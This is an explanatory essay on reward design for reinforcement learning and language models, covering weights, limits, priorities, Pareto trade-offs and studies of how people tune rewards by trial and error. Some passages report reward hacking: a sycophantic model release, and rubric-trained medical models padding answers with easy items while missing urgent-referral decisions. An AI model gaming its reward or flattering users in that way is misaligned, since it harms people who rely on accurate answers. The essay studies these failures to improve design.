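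A designer can weaken a signal without changing its weight, simply by adding another signal. Suppose three signals have weights of 2, 1 and 1, so the first has half the total. Adding a fourth with a weight of 2 cuts the first one's share to a third. If the first signal discouraged agreeable answers and the new one favours them, as OpenAI says user ratings sometimes do, the new signal also counteracts the first.

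Testing each change separately can't show how the changes work together. But OpenAI also tested the combined model, and the results looked good in both its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of its checks before release tested for sycophancy. So the failure came partly from the weighting and partly from not measuring sycophancy. It is unclear how much each contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or the effect of removing each change.

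### Equal weights, unequal influence

Many developers now train language models with rubrics, checklists of what a good answer should contain. A second language model, the judge, checks the answer against each item, and a program combines the results. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sets out the standard version, in which the reward is the sum of the weights of the items the answer satisfies, adjusted so that rewards are comparable across prompts with different rubrics.

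Giving every item the same weight doesn't give every item the same influence, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show. Their judge gives a score for how confident it is that an answer satisfies an item. The gap between its average scores for answers that do and don't satisfy the item is the item's gain, and

effective weight = chosen weight × gain

If the judge's scores differ by 30 points on one item and 10 on another, the first item counts three times as much. With one judge model, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

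Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores so that every item had the same gain, and this usually made the results worse. They did this using the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. On one dataset, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Part of the reason is that when an item has a small gain, its scores often have to be multiplied by a large number, which also magnifies their errors. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how much any one item could contribute to the difference between two answers.

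### When the chosen weight disappears

The training algorithm can also change what a weight does. A popular one for language models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

A = (r − average) / standard deviation

The result, A, is the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

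Suppose a model writes two correct answers, one short and one long. The reward is 1 for being correct plus a bonus of λ for being short, so the answers earn 1 + λ and 1. The average is 1 + λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 for any positive λ. A bonus of 0.001, chosen because brevity hardly matters, therefore pushes the model towards short answers in this group as strongly as a bonus of 1.

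*LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives this cancellation for groups of any size in which every answer is correct. The cancellation also happens when every answer is wrong, so the model learns to prefer short wrong answers to long ones, even if the long ones were closer to a solution. The weight affects the balance only when some answers in the group are right and others are wrong.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) avoid the cancellation by normalising each reward separately before applying the weights. This improved results on several tasks, but the weights still didn't work as expected. In one experiment, they trained a model on competition mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length.

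On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest, lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so across a wide range of weights the model first learns to keep answers short, often at the expense of correctness.

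Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With their algorithm, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the length weight now had a steady and predictable effect. The weight became useful once the designers had written the right interaction by hand, making the value of brevity depend on correctness.

In another experiment, giving one dimension of quality more weight didn't always improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training two language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of how work is done. Giving one dimension three times the weight of the others failed to improve that dimension in the smaller language model. In the larger one, every unequal weighting made the process models more understandable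 but their syntax worse, whichever dimension had the extra weight.

### Buying back a missed decision

The strongest evidence against relying on weights comes from medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on language models trained on rubrics whose criteria were combined in a plain weighted sum. A 4-billion-parameter model's average rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

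Every item in a weighted sum adds a fixed amount to the reward, however hard it is to satisfy. If a reminder to drink water has the same weight as a correct decision about urgency, the model gets as much reward for the reminder, which is far easier. Before training, the researchers confirmed this by editing the model's answers. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a simple paraphrase changed it.

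They then changed one thing at a time:

| Reward for the 4-billion-parameter model | Rubric score | Score on doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

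Changing the weights didn't help, but scoring the same items in groups recovered about a third of the loss. An item earns nothing unless the answer also satisfies the rest of its group. If a group has three items and the model satisfies each of the other two half the time, independently, improving on the third adds only a quarter of the reward that the group's full weight would suggest. The model therefore gains less reward from satisfying easy items in a group it usually fails.

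These results leave open whether other weights could work. A designer could give the decision about urgency more weight than everything else combined, so that no amount of extra advice would make up for getting it wrong. But the model would still earn points for adding that advice, and could still add so much that the decision is hard to find. Grouping also left some of this problem, because the groups' scores are still added together. With grouping, the score on the doctors' criteria stayed well below the untrained model's. Language models rather than doctors judged the answers, though judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum.

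The damage depends on the task. On writing tasks, training with the weighted sum raised the corresponding score by 16 points. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that models may work extra material into the writing rather than tack it on.

### Fixed or changing weights

Several groups have concluded that weights should change during training. Once a model has mastered an item, nearly all its answers satisfy it, so the item is little help in telling which answer is better. *SAW* (2026) argues that, with fixed weights, the random variation left in the rewards for mastered items overwhelms the signal from items the model is still learning. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a system that shifts weight towards the kinds of items a model keeps failing.

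Wei and colleagues adjust the weights on correctness and length at every training step. A reward gets more weight when it varies a lot between answers and is far from its maximum, but the weight on correctness never falls below a minimum. On five mathematics benchmarks, their method had the highest accuracy of the comparable methods they tested, and its answers were much shorter than the original model's.

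In these methods, a weight expresses how much something matters and also determines what the model learns next. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes how much a criterion should count from how well it tells the current answers apart. Knox and colleagues' plan for crash penalties keeps the two purposes separate because the temporary weights end at the true ones. *MetaRubric* partly separates them by starting from base weights that rank items from "nice-to-have" up to dangerous errors and limiting how far training can move them. But when the weights follow statistics from training, nobody has chosen the final trade-off between factors, and it may be hard to say what it is.

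Another reason to change the weights is mathematical, since fixed weights can't reach some of the best trade-offs, as *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) points out. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two goals. With weights of w and 1 − w, the balanced policy's weighted score is always 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. No value of w gives the balanced policy the highest score, even though neither of the others beats it on both goals.

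The argument is weaker if only averages matter, because tossing a coin before each run to choose between the two extreme policies gives an average of 0.5 on both goals, compared with 0.4 for the balanced policy. The balanced policy is preferable only if each run has to be balanced, as it does for a patient who needs an answer that is both correct and clear. In that case the person's preferences contain an interaction, and changing the weights over time deals with it only indirectly.

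Fixed weights can still work well. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use software tools safely, with a reward that put fixed weights on tool choice, tool inputs, response safety and helpfulness. One model's average risk score across four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on a test of ordinary tool use fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. A simpler rule-based reward reduced the risk score only to 24.2%.

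Loye and colleagues use different weights for harmful, sensitive and harmless requests instead of a single weighted sum, so the trade-off between safety and helpfulness depends on the type of request. They penalize the whole dimension when the model breaks a strict rule, such as a required order of steps, however well it does on that dimension's other items. An answer that runs out of space gets −0.5 regardless of its content. They also subtract 0.6 when the final response contains no reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to satisfy the safety rules by skipping its reasoning.

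## Using limits and priorities in place of weights

An engineer might object that the designer doesn't need to set an exchange rate between battery charge and parcels. The designer can require the robot to keep enough charge for the trip home, and otherwise let it deliver as many parcels as it can.

For the delivery robot, the rule is

b ≥ 0.1d + 5

where b is the charge in per cent, d is the distance to the charger in metres and 5 is the reserve. This is the same as requiring the earlier shortfall term to be zero, so the designer has moved the interaction from the reward into the limit. A flat limit would avoid the interaction, and Bischoff and colleagues used one of 20% in their warehouse. But if the robot may be 400 metres from its charger, a flat limit has to be 45% to keep the same reserve. A robot 20 metres away, which needs only 7%, would then have to recharge with almost half its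 battery left.

Engineers do write limits that depend on distance. *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems* (2018) requires each robot to keep enough charge to reach its charger with a minimum reserve left over, based on an upper estimate of the energy needed. Walls can make the trip longer than the straight-line distance, so the controller in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses the path the robot will take back. Mistakes in the formula are as harmful in a limit as in a reward. The rule above, for example, ignores heavy loads, so it can strand a loaded robot just as the shortfall term could.

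A controller can enforce a limit during training too, by correcting any action that would break it. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026), a simulated agent had to visit one of two moving charging stations at regular intervals. It met this requirement 99.56% of the time across all of its training.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The designer can instead limit how often the robot runs flat, and leave the learner to find out how charge and distance lead to that outcome. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent has to

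maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ limit

Here π is the policy, J_R is its average return and J_C is the average total of some cost. For the robot, the cost could be 1 for a trip that ends with a flat battery and 0 for any other trip. A limit of 0.001 then allows one flat battery per thousand trips on average.

Many algorithms solve this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty. They maximise

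J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − limit)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a weight that the algorithm sets for itself. After each round of training it calculates

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C − limit))

where η is a step size. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1,000 and the untrained robot strands itself on 5% of its trips. Then λ rises by 1,000 × 0.049, so a stranding now costs 49 points, while a parcel earns 10. If the next round brings strandings down to 1%, λ rises by another 9 to 58. It stops rising when the rate reaches one in a thousand, and falls if the robot becomes more careful than that. With an indifference point, the designer chooses a penalty and works out the risk it implies. Here the designer chooses the risk and the algorithm looks for the penalty.

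Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much searching this can save. Their video-game character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and staying off lava and keeping some energy in reserve, each 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, all seven weights met it, and many also performed well on the main task. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations worked well. With all three, none of the 343 did. A finer search might have found some, but each combination takes a full training run.

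Self-adjusting multipliers worked when Roy and colleagues imposed each of five requirements on its own. When they imposed all five together, the agent obeyed them but stopped trying to reach the goal. They solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of runs, and letting that requirement's multiplier boost the main reward.

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and removed the reward altogether. They wanted a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up, and described the task entirely through limits on its final pose, falls, contact between its body and the floor, leg speed and tilt. The robot learned to stand in simulation and then stood in reality, while none of five hand-written rewards got it to the target pose. Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that every reward would fail. Each of the five had only a term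 for pose and a penalty for falling, so their failure is weaker evidence than the search by Roy and colleagues.

Someone also has to choose the step size η, but a suitable value seems easier to find. In *Position*, which argues for limits over fixed penalties, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed weights and as step sizes. None of the weights came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The classifier's accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable weight. But they argue that an algorithm with a poor step size is still solving the right problem, though badly, whereas a poor weight gives it the wrong one.

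Supporters of limits also think they make designers more accountable. Raising the limit from one stranding in a thousand trips to one in five hundred is plainly a decision to accept more stranded robots, whereas reducing a penalty from 50 to 40 looks like routine tuning.

### What a limit leaves out

These methods don't guarantee that the agent will respect the limit. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. It compares two rules for adjusting the multiplier and finds that neither is consistently better. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, agents trained with one rule had an average cost of 27.47.

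Their results also show that a limit can hide a severe trade-off. In that navigation task, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 under the other rule cut the average return from 22.83 to 6.62. In another task, the same change made almost no difference. A designer who picks 10 because it sounds safe would have to train agents at several limits to find out whether that choice greatly reduces the return.

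A limit of "never" is especially awkward. If the robot's battery sometimes fails without warning, no policy can bring strandings down to zero, and λ keeps growing. Roy and colleagues tested this by forbidding an agent from ever touching the ground. The multiplier rose until the agent's performance collapsed, though capping the multipliers' share of the total prevented the collapse.

Limits also suit some aims better than others. Suppose the hospital allows its robot to wake two patients a night. The robot then has no reason to wake fewer than two, even if being quieter would take only a few more seconds. It also may not wake a third to deliver an urgent sample. In effect, sleep has no weight below the limit and infinite weight above it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend limits for requirements and penalties for preferences, and most people's feelings about noise at night are probably preferences.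 The hospital could let the limit rise when a sample is urgent, but somebody would then have to specify that interaction by hand.

### Strict priorities

Another way to avoid weights is to rank the aims by priority. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes algorithms that maximise a first reward, then use a second reward to choose among the policies that do best on the first, and so on. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letters of two words affect their order only if the first letters are the same. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics have this structure, with human safety ranked above obedience and obedience above the robot's survival.

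If the delivery robot's first priority is to avoid running out of battery and its second is to deliver parcels, it will never leave the charger. It can't get stranded there, while even the shortest trip carries a tiny risk. Under a strict priority order, a one-in-a-billion reduction in that risk outweighs delivering any number of parcels.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a milder example, in which an agent tries to obey norms first and earn reward second. Its three actions score 0, −1 and −0.2 for obeying the norms and earn rewards of 10, 20 and 15. Under a strict order of priority, the agent chooses the first action. The proposed remedy is a tolerance, which lets the agent treat small differences in norm scores as ties. With a tolerance of 0.2 it chooses the reward of 15, and with a tolerance of 1 it chooses the reward of 20. An expert has to set the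 tolerance, and so must again judge how much of one aim to give up for another.

Practical systems often combine priorities with limits. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an agent from recorded data, first to minimise a safety cost and then to maximise reward. The second stage could undo the first, so it also penalises the safety cost, using a multiplier that rises when the cost exceeds a set budget. They report fewer safety violations and better performance than rival methods that use limits.

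Another common compromise is to set a threshold, so that the agent pursues its first aim only until the result is good enough, then turns to the next. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier methods for ordered aims lacked theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They propose fixes that help in many cases.

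### Compromises that weights can't reach

A weighted sum can fail to select a balanced policy whatever the weights, as the earlier example with three policies showed, but a designer can require one directly by setting a limit or threshold. In *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Ding (2022) studies a small problem called Space Traders, in which a trader takes a shipment to another planet and returns with the payment. For each leg, the trader can travel slowly and safely, travel faster with a 10% chance of failure, or teleport instantly with a 15% chance of failure. The aim is to finish as quickly as possible on average while succeeding at least 88% of the time.

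Four of the nine combinations are enough to show the problem. The last three columns give a weighted score, w × success rate − average time, for three values of w.

| Way out, way back | Success rate | Average time | w = 60 | w = 80 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow | 100% | 22 | 38.0 | 58.0 | **78.0** |
| Faster, slow | 90% | 14.5 | 39.5 | 57.5 | 75.5 |
| Teleport, slow | 85% | 8.5 | 42.5 | **59.5** | 76.5 |
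| Teleport, teleport | 72% | 0 | **43.4** | 57.8 | 72.3 |

The trader should travel faster on the way out and slowly on the way back, since this is the quickest combination with a success rate of at least 88%. But no value of w gives this combination the highest score, because it scores at least as well as two slow legs only if w is 75 or less, and at least as well as teleporting out only if w is 120 or more.

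This happens because, on a graph of success against time, the compromise falls on the worse side of a straight line between the two neighbouring options. It sits in a dent in the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on every aim. Researchers call a front with such a dent non-convex. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), agents that used weighted sums missed solutions in such dents, while a method that kept the aims separate found most of the front.

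Choosing at random removes the dent, as the coin toss did for the three policies. If the trader takes the slow route both ways on one trip in five and teleports out on the other four, the success rate is exactly 88% and the average time is 11.2, below 14.5. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, the outcomes achievable this way form a convex set. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar result to defend weighted sums, arguing that for any point on the front, some set of weights recovers it.

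Setting w = 90 recovers the right policy only in a weak sense. Both options in the mixture score 68, and so does every mixture of them, so the right policy ties for the highest score. An agent maximising the score has no reason to choose one trip in five rather than none or all.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a task that could easily arise in a hospital. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas and as much of the rest as possible in the corridor between them. If one area earns more reward, the robot ignores the other, and if they earn the same, it gains nothing by visiting both. Setting a minimum time for each area states the requirement exactly, but ordinary multiplier methods may not settle on a policy that meets both limits, because they are also maximising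 a weighted sum at any given moment.

If choosing at random is unacceptable, as it may be with patients, the designer has to state the target directly, but an agent can still miss it by considering only the rest of the trip. Once the trader has reached the second planet, travelling faster has a 90% chance of success from there and takes less time than the slow route, so an agent that checks the 88% target at that point will choose it. But if it also travelled faster on the way out, its overall success rate is only 81%. Ding found that an agent could reliably learn the right policy by committing to both legs in advance, but this method doesn't scale to larger problems.

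### Choosing after seeing the results

The designer can also put off the trade-off until after training. The computer produces a set of policies, ideally the whole Pareto front, and a person picks one. For the hospital robot, one policy might wake four patients a week and deliver one sample late, while another wakes one patient and delivers three samples late. The nurses can choose between these without saying how many woken patients a late sample is worth.

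This is an advantage because people may find actual results easier to judge than weights. But some interactions remain. If a late blood sample matters more than late post, the menu needs a separate column for each. If waking someone at 3 a.m. is worse than at 10 p.m., the column for waking people has to be split by time too. The menu also leaves out any factor that nobody listed.

The menu of policies also grows quickly with the number of aims. Two aims have one ratio of weights to vary, so trying ten values gives up to ten policies. The eight attributes of good driving have seven ratios, and trying ten values of each makes ten million combinations. Ding describes a method that finds the best policy for every set of weights, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of aims, so it can handle only about five.

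A single neural network can take the preferences as an input and adjust its behaviour to match, which avoids training a separate policy for each combination. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for such networks, shows that they can still miss parts of the front, even with a scoring formula that handles dents better than a weighted sum does.

### One reward or several

These methods reflect a dispute about whether a single number is the right way to describe an agent's goals. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising one reward could account for all the abilities we associate with intelligence. They wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of aims, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, and expected a general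 solution to cover those cases too.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that a list of rewards is more general than a single reward, which is a list with one entry. A method that handles lists therefore also handles single rewards, but not the reverse. They add that weighted sums miss compromises in the concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a strict order of priorities. An agent that has learned about each aim separately can also adapt almost at once when people's preferences change, while one that has seen only the total has to learn again. They consider a single reward too dangerous for very capable AI, even if it would be enough to produce such AI.

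Some of these objections apply more to weighted sums than to single rewards in general, because a reward can contain thresholds, products or a shortfall term and still be one number. The point about strict priorities is correct when outcomes vary continuously, but with a finite number of policies, a large enough penalty leads to the same choice. A strict order is also rarely what people want, as the robot that never leaves its charger shows. Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that pain and hunger can't be combined into one signal, because an animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours. That difference in urgency could equally be an interaction, with the weights of pain and hunger depending on the animal's condition.

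Their point about changing preferences is harder to answer. Once a designer adds noise and lateness together, nobody can recover the two amounts from the total. Keeping them separate takes little effort and lets the hospital change its preferences later.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve their two-area problem by keeping the requirements separate and letting the multipliers continue to change after training, while the robot is at work. As the robot spends time in one area, the multiplier for the neglected area rises until going there becomes worthwhile. The robot receives the current multipliers, along with its position, as part of its description of the situation. Training is then an ordinary problem with a single reward, and the researchers prove that the robot's behaviour meets both requirements in the long run. The fixed weights failed because the importance of visiting an area depends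 on how long the robot has neglected it.

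## Testing and revising a reward by trial and error

Designers rarely get the behaviour they want at the first attempt, whether they use weights, limits or priorities. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then change a number or add a term and train again until the result looks right. Knox and colleagues call this trial-and-error reward design. All eight groups that described their methods for the audit of driving rewards worked this way, and Shi and Knox report that the practice is still common among experts.

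Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people at two large companies' AI research divisions and two American universities who had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Most judged it by watching the trained agent (18 people) or by plotting a measure of its performance (15). Only two scored example trajectories, a check that needs no training. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole. Thirteen had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving, and 11 had changed the learning algorithm or its settings for the same reason.

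Trial and error can reveal an interaction nobody foresaw, since a mistake like a delivery robot stranded in a corridor is easy to notice. But the designer has to test the combination of factors that causes the mistake. Suppose the engineers try the robot near the charger with a full battery, far away with a full battery, and near the charger with a low one. A reward that ignores the interaction may pass all three tests, because the robot gets stranded only when it is far away with a low battery. With ten factors there are far more combinations to try, and the designer has to retrain the agent after every change to the reward before testing any of them.

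### Four numbers for hunger and thirst

Booth and colleagues also watched people test and revise rewards in a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent lives on a grid of 16 squares with a few walls, with food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, it can move one square, eat or drink. Eating keeps hunger away for only one step, and the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step, and only drinking removes it. The task metric is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry.

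The delivery robot has much the same problem, with the charger replacing the water and parcels replacing the food. The main difference is that thirst begins at random, while a battery runs down steadily.

A reward for this task is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

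The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] matches the task exactly because it gives one point for every step without hunger. All the available algorithms could learn from it. The designer already knew the factors, and could express any interaction between hunger and thirst because each combination has its own number. The study therefore removed both difficulties in the argument against hand design.

All thirty participants had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. The screen plotted the true task metric as each agent trained. The ten people with the best agents earned a $10 bonus.

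Booth and colleagues called a reward valid if its best policy did as well on the task metric as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when the two were as far apart as possible. All but one of the participants (97%) had added shaping, although nobody needed it.

Chance may explain part of the drop from 83% to 47%. The computer moved the food and water each time someone trained a new agent, and 4 of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and someone who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing such a placement.

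### Why drinking paid better than eating

One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. The resulting reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

To see why, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and that drinking at every step keeps thirst away. On a typical trip that reaches the food in time, the agent earns:

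- 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 for walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty
- 9 × 1.0 = 9 for nine meals
- −0.35 for a tenth meal, when thirst returns
- 9 × −1.0 = −9 for walking back, hungry and thirsty
- 0.3 for a drink

The trip earns 2.65 points in 29 steps, while standing at the water for the same number of steps earns 8.7. This comparison also overstates the trip's value, because the agent becomes thirsty before it can eat on 61% of attempts.

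The table gives the average points per step when the failed trips are included, for this reward, another participant's reward and the plain task reward. (The calculation ignores the 200-step limit and any shrinking of later rewards.)

| Reward | Staying at the water | Fetching food 3 steps away | Fetching food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0] | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
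| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

With the reward in the middle row, the agent fetches nearby food but stays at the water when the food is far away. The parked delivery robot likewise served the near rooms and ignored the far ones. The participant who wrote the agent's reward had noticed the danger, remarking that an agent rewarded for avoiding thirst "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water", but the reward still gives half a point for being hungry at the water.

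According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants set the numbers by ranking how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a situation. They had confused reward with value, as the designer of the bonus for a charged battery did. One participant reasoned about only three of the four situations and gave the last "some arbitrary small value".

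This is good evidence that people write bad rewards, but it doesn't show that interactions are the cause. The participants failed at a task where a weighted sum is enough, with a weight of 1 on being fed and 0 on thirst. Most would have succeeded if they had followed the textbook's advice and scored only the outcome. The study does show how an interaction can make a reward fail even when the designer didn't intend one. Whether fetching food is worthwhile depends on the distance, which the reward leaves out, so the same four numbers can work in one layout and fail in another.

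The study was also limited to one small task, and 29 of the 30 participants were students, seven of them undergraduates. The first 12 participants worked on a larger grid, which Booth and colleagues shrank after seeing people struggle. An hour is also much less time than an engineer would spend on a real robot. On the other hand, rewards for real robots involve more than two factors, and their designers seldom have a true task metric plotted on the screen.

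### Rewards that suit only one set-up

A reward may specify the task correctly and still work only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it performs better than another reward in the set-ups where the designer tried it, but worse across a wider range of set-ups. The term comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely but do badly on new ones.

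To find out how common this is, they trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, ten times each, using a simple algorithm called Q-learning. They then repeated the training after changing either the discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards, or the learning rate, which controls how far each experience changes the agent's estimates. They also trained agents on 107 of the participants' own rewards, all valid in the easier layouts, using Q-learning and three algorithms based on neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN). They scored each reward by the number of steps the agent spent without hunger over all of training, so a reward scored higher if the agent learned quickly from it.

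They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau-b. If there are no ties, this is the share of reward pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings.

| Set-ups compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
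| Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that two set-ups agree on which of two rewards is better about 54% of the time, barely more than chance. Some rewards performed very differently from one set-up to another. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], agents trained by DDQN were fed for an average of 46 of the 200 steps, while those trained by A2C almost never ate.

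These correlations probably overstate the problem a little. With ten training runs per reward, each ranking still contains a good deal of chance, which pushes the correlations towards zero. Besides affecting learning, the discount factor may change which policy is best, because at 0.5 a reward nine steps away counts for 1/512 of its full amount. But Booth and colleagues retrained agents up to 1,000 more times on some of the rewards that had changed most, and the differences remained.

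They looked for the same problem in the participants' work. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which led to about 28 fed steps per run with DDQN, in favour of [−5, 15, 5, 100], which led to about 0.2.

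That 68% is a generous count, because a rejected reward had to win with only one of the three algorithms, and by only four steps in 200. The test also left out the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen, so the submitted reward may have worked better with those. Still, the test shows that people often reject a reward that would have worked better with a different algorithm or settings.

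Knox and colleagues suspected overfitting before anyone had measured it. They point out that designers probably train the agent for longer once they have settled on a reward, so even the final training run differs from the ones used for tuning. If researchers then compare several algorithms on that reward, the algorithm they used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Rewards chosen by automated search can overfit too. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), learning collapsed under such a reward once the agent could use a shortcut that was absent during the search.

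Knox and colleagues also object to trial and error in principle, because the reward defines the problem, and nobody should change a problem to suit one candidate solution. They allow two exceptions. A designer may tune a shaping reward, which is meant only to help the agent learn, and may revise the reward after the agent's behaviour changes their understanding of what the task requires. For example, if a designer learns from a stranded robot that battery and distance interact, adding the interaction to the reward is a legitimate correction.

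Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the problem and one that serves as a setting of the learning algorithm. The designer can then tune the second freely and judge every agent by the first, which stays fixed. The fixed reward is easy to write when the task metric is a count of meals. For the hospital robot, it has to specify the trade-off between late samples and woken patients, and tuning the second reward won't determine that trade-off.

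### One environment at a time

Several groups have built tools to make the loop faster or more reliable and tested them on people. Most build on an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It is good evidence about the situations the designer had in mind and weak evidence about others. The paper's robot works out which true rewards could have led the designer to write this one, and acts cautiously where those rewards differ.

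Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the idea to save the designer work. They describe a familiar frustration, in which a change to the reward corrects the behaviour in one environment and breaks it in another. Their solution is to let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. A program then looks for a single set of true weights that would explain them all. For each environment it assumes

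P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × R)

Here R is the total that the robot's behaviour under the written reward would earn if w were the true weights, and β measures how reliable the designer is. The program multiplies these probabilities across environments. Suppose β is 1 and the behaviour in one environment would earn 10 points under one candidate and 8 under another. Ignoring a normalising term, the first candidate is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second. With three such environments, it is about 400 times as likely. The robot then plans with the average of the weights that remain plausible.

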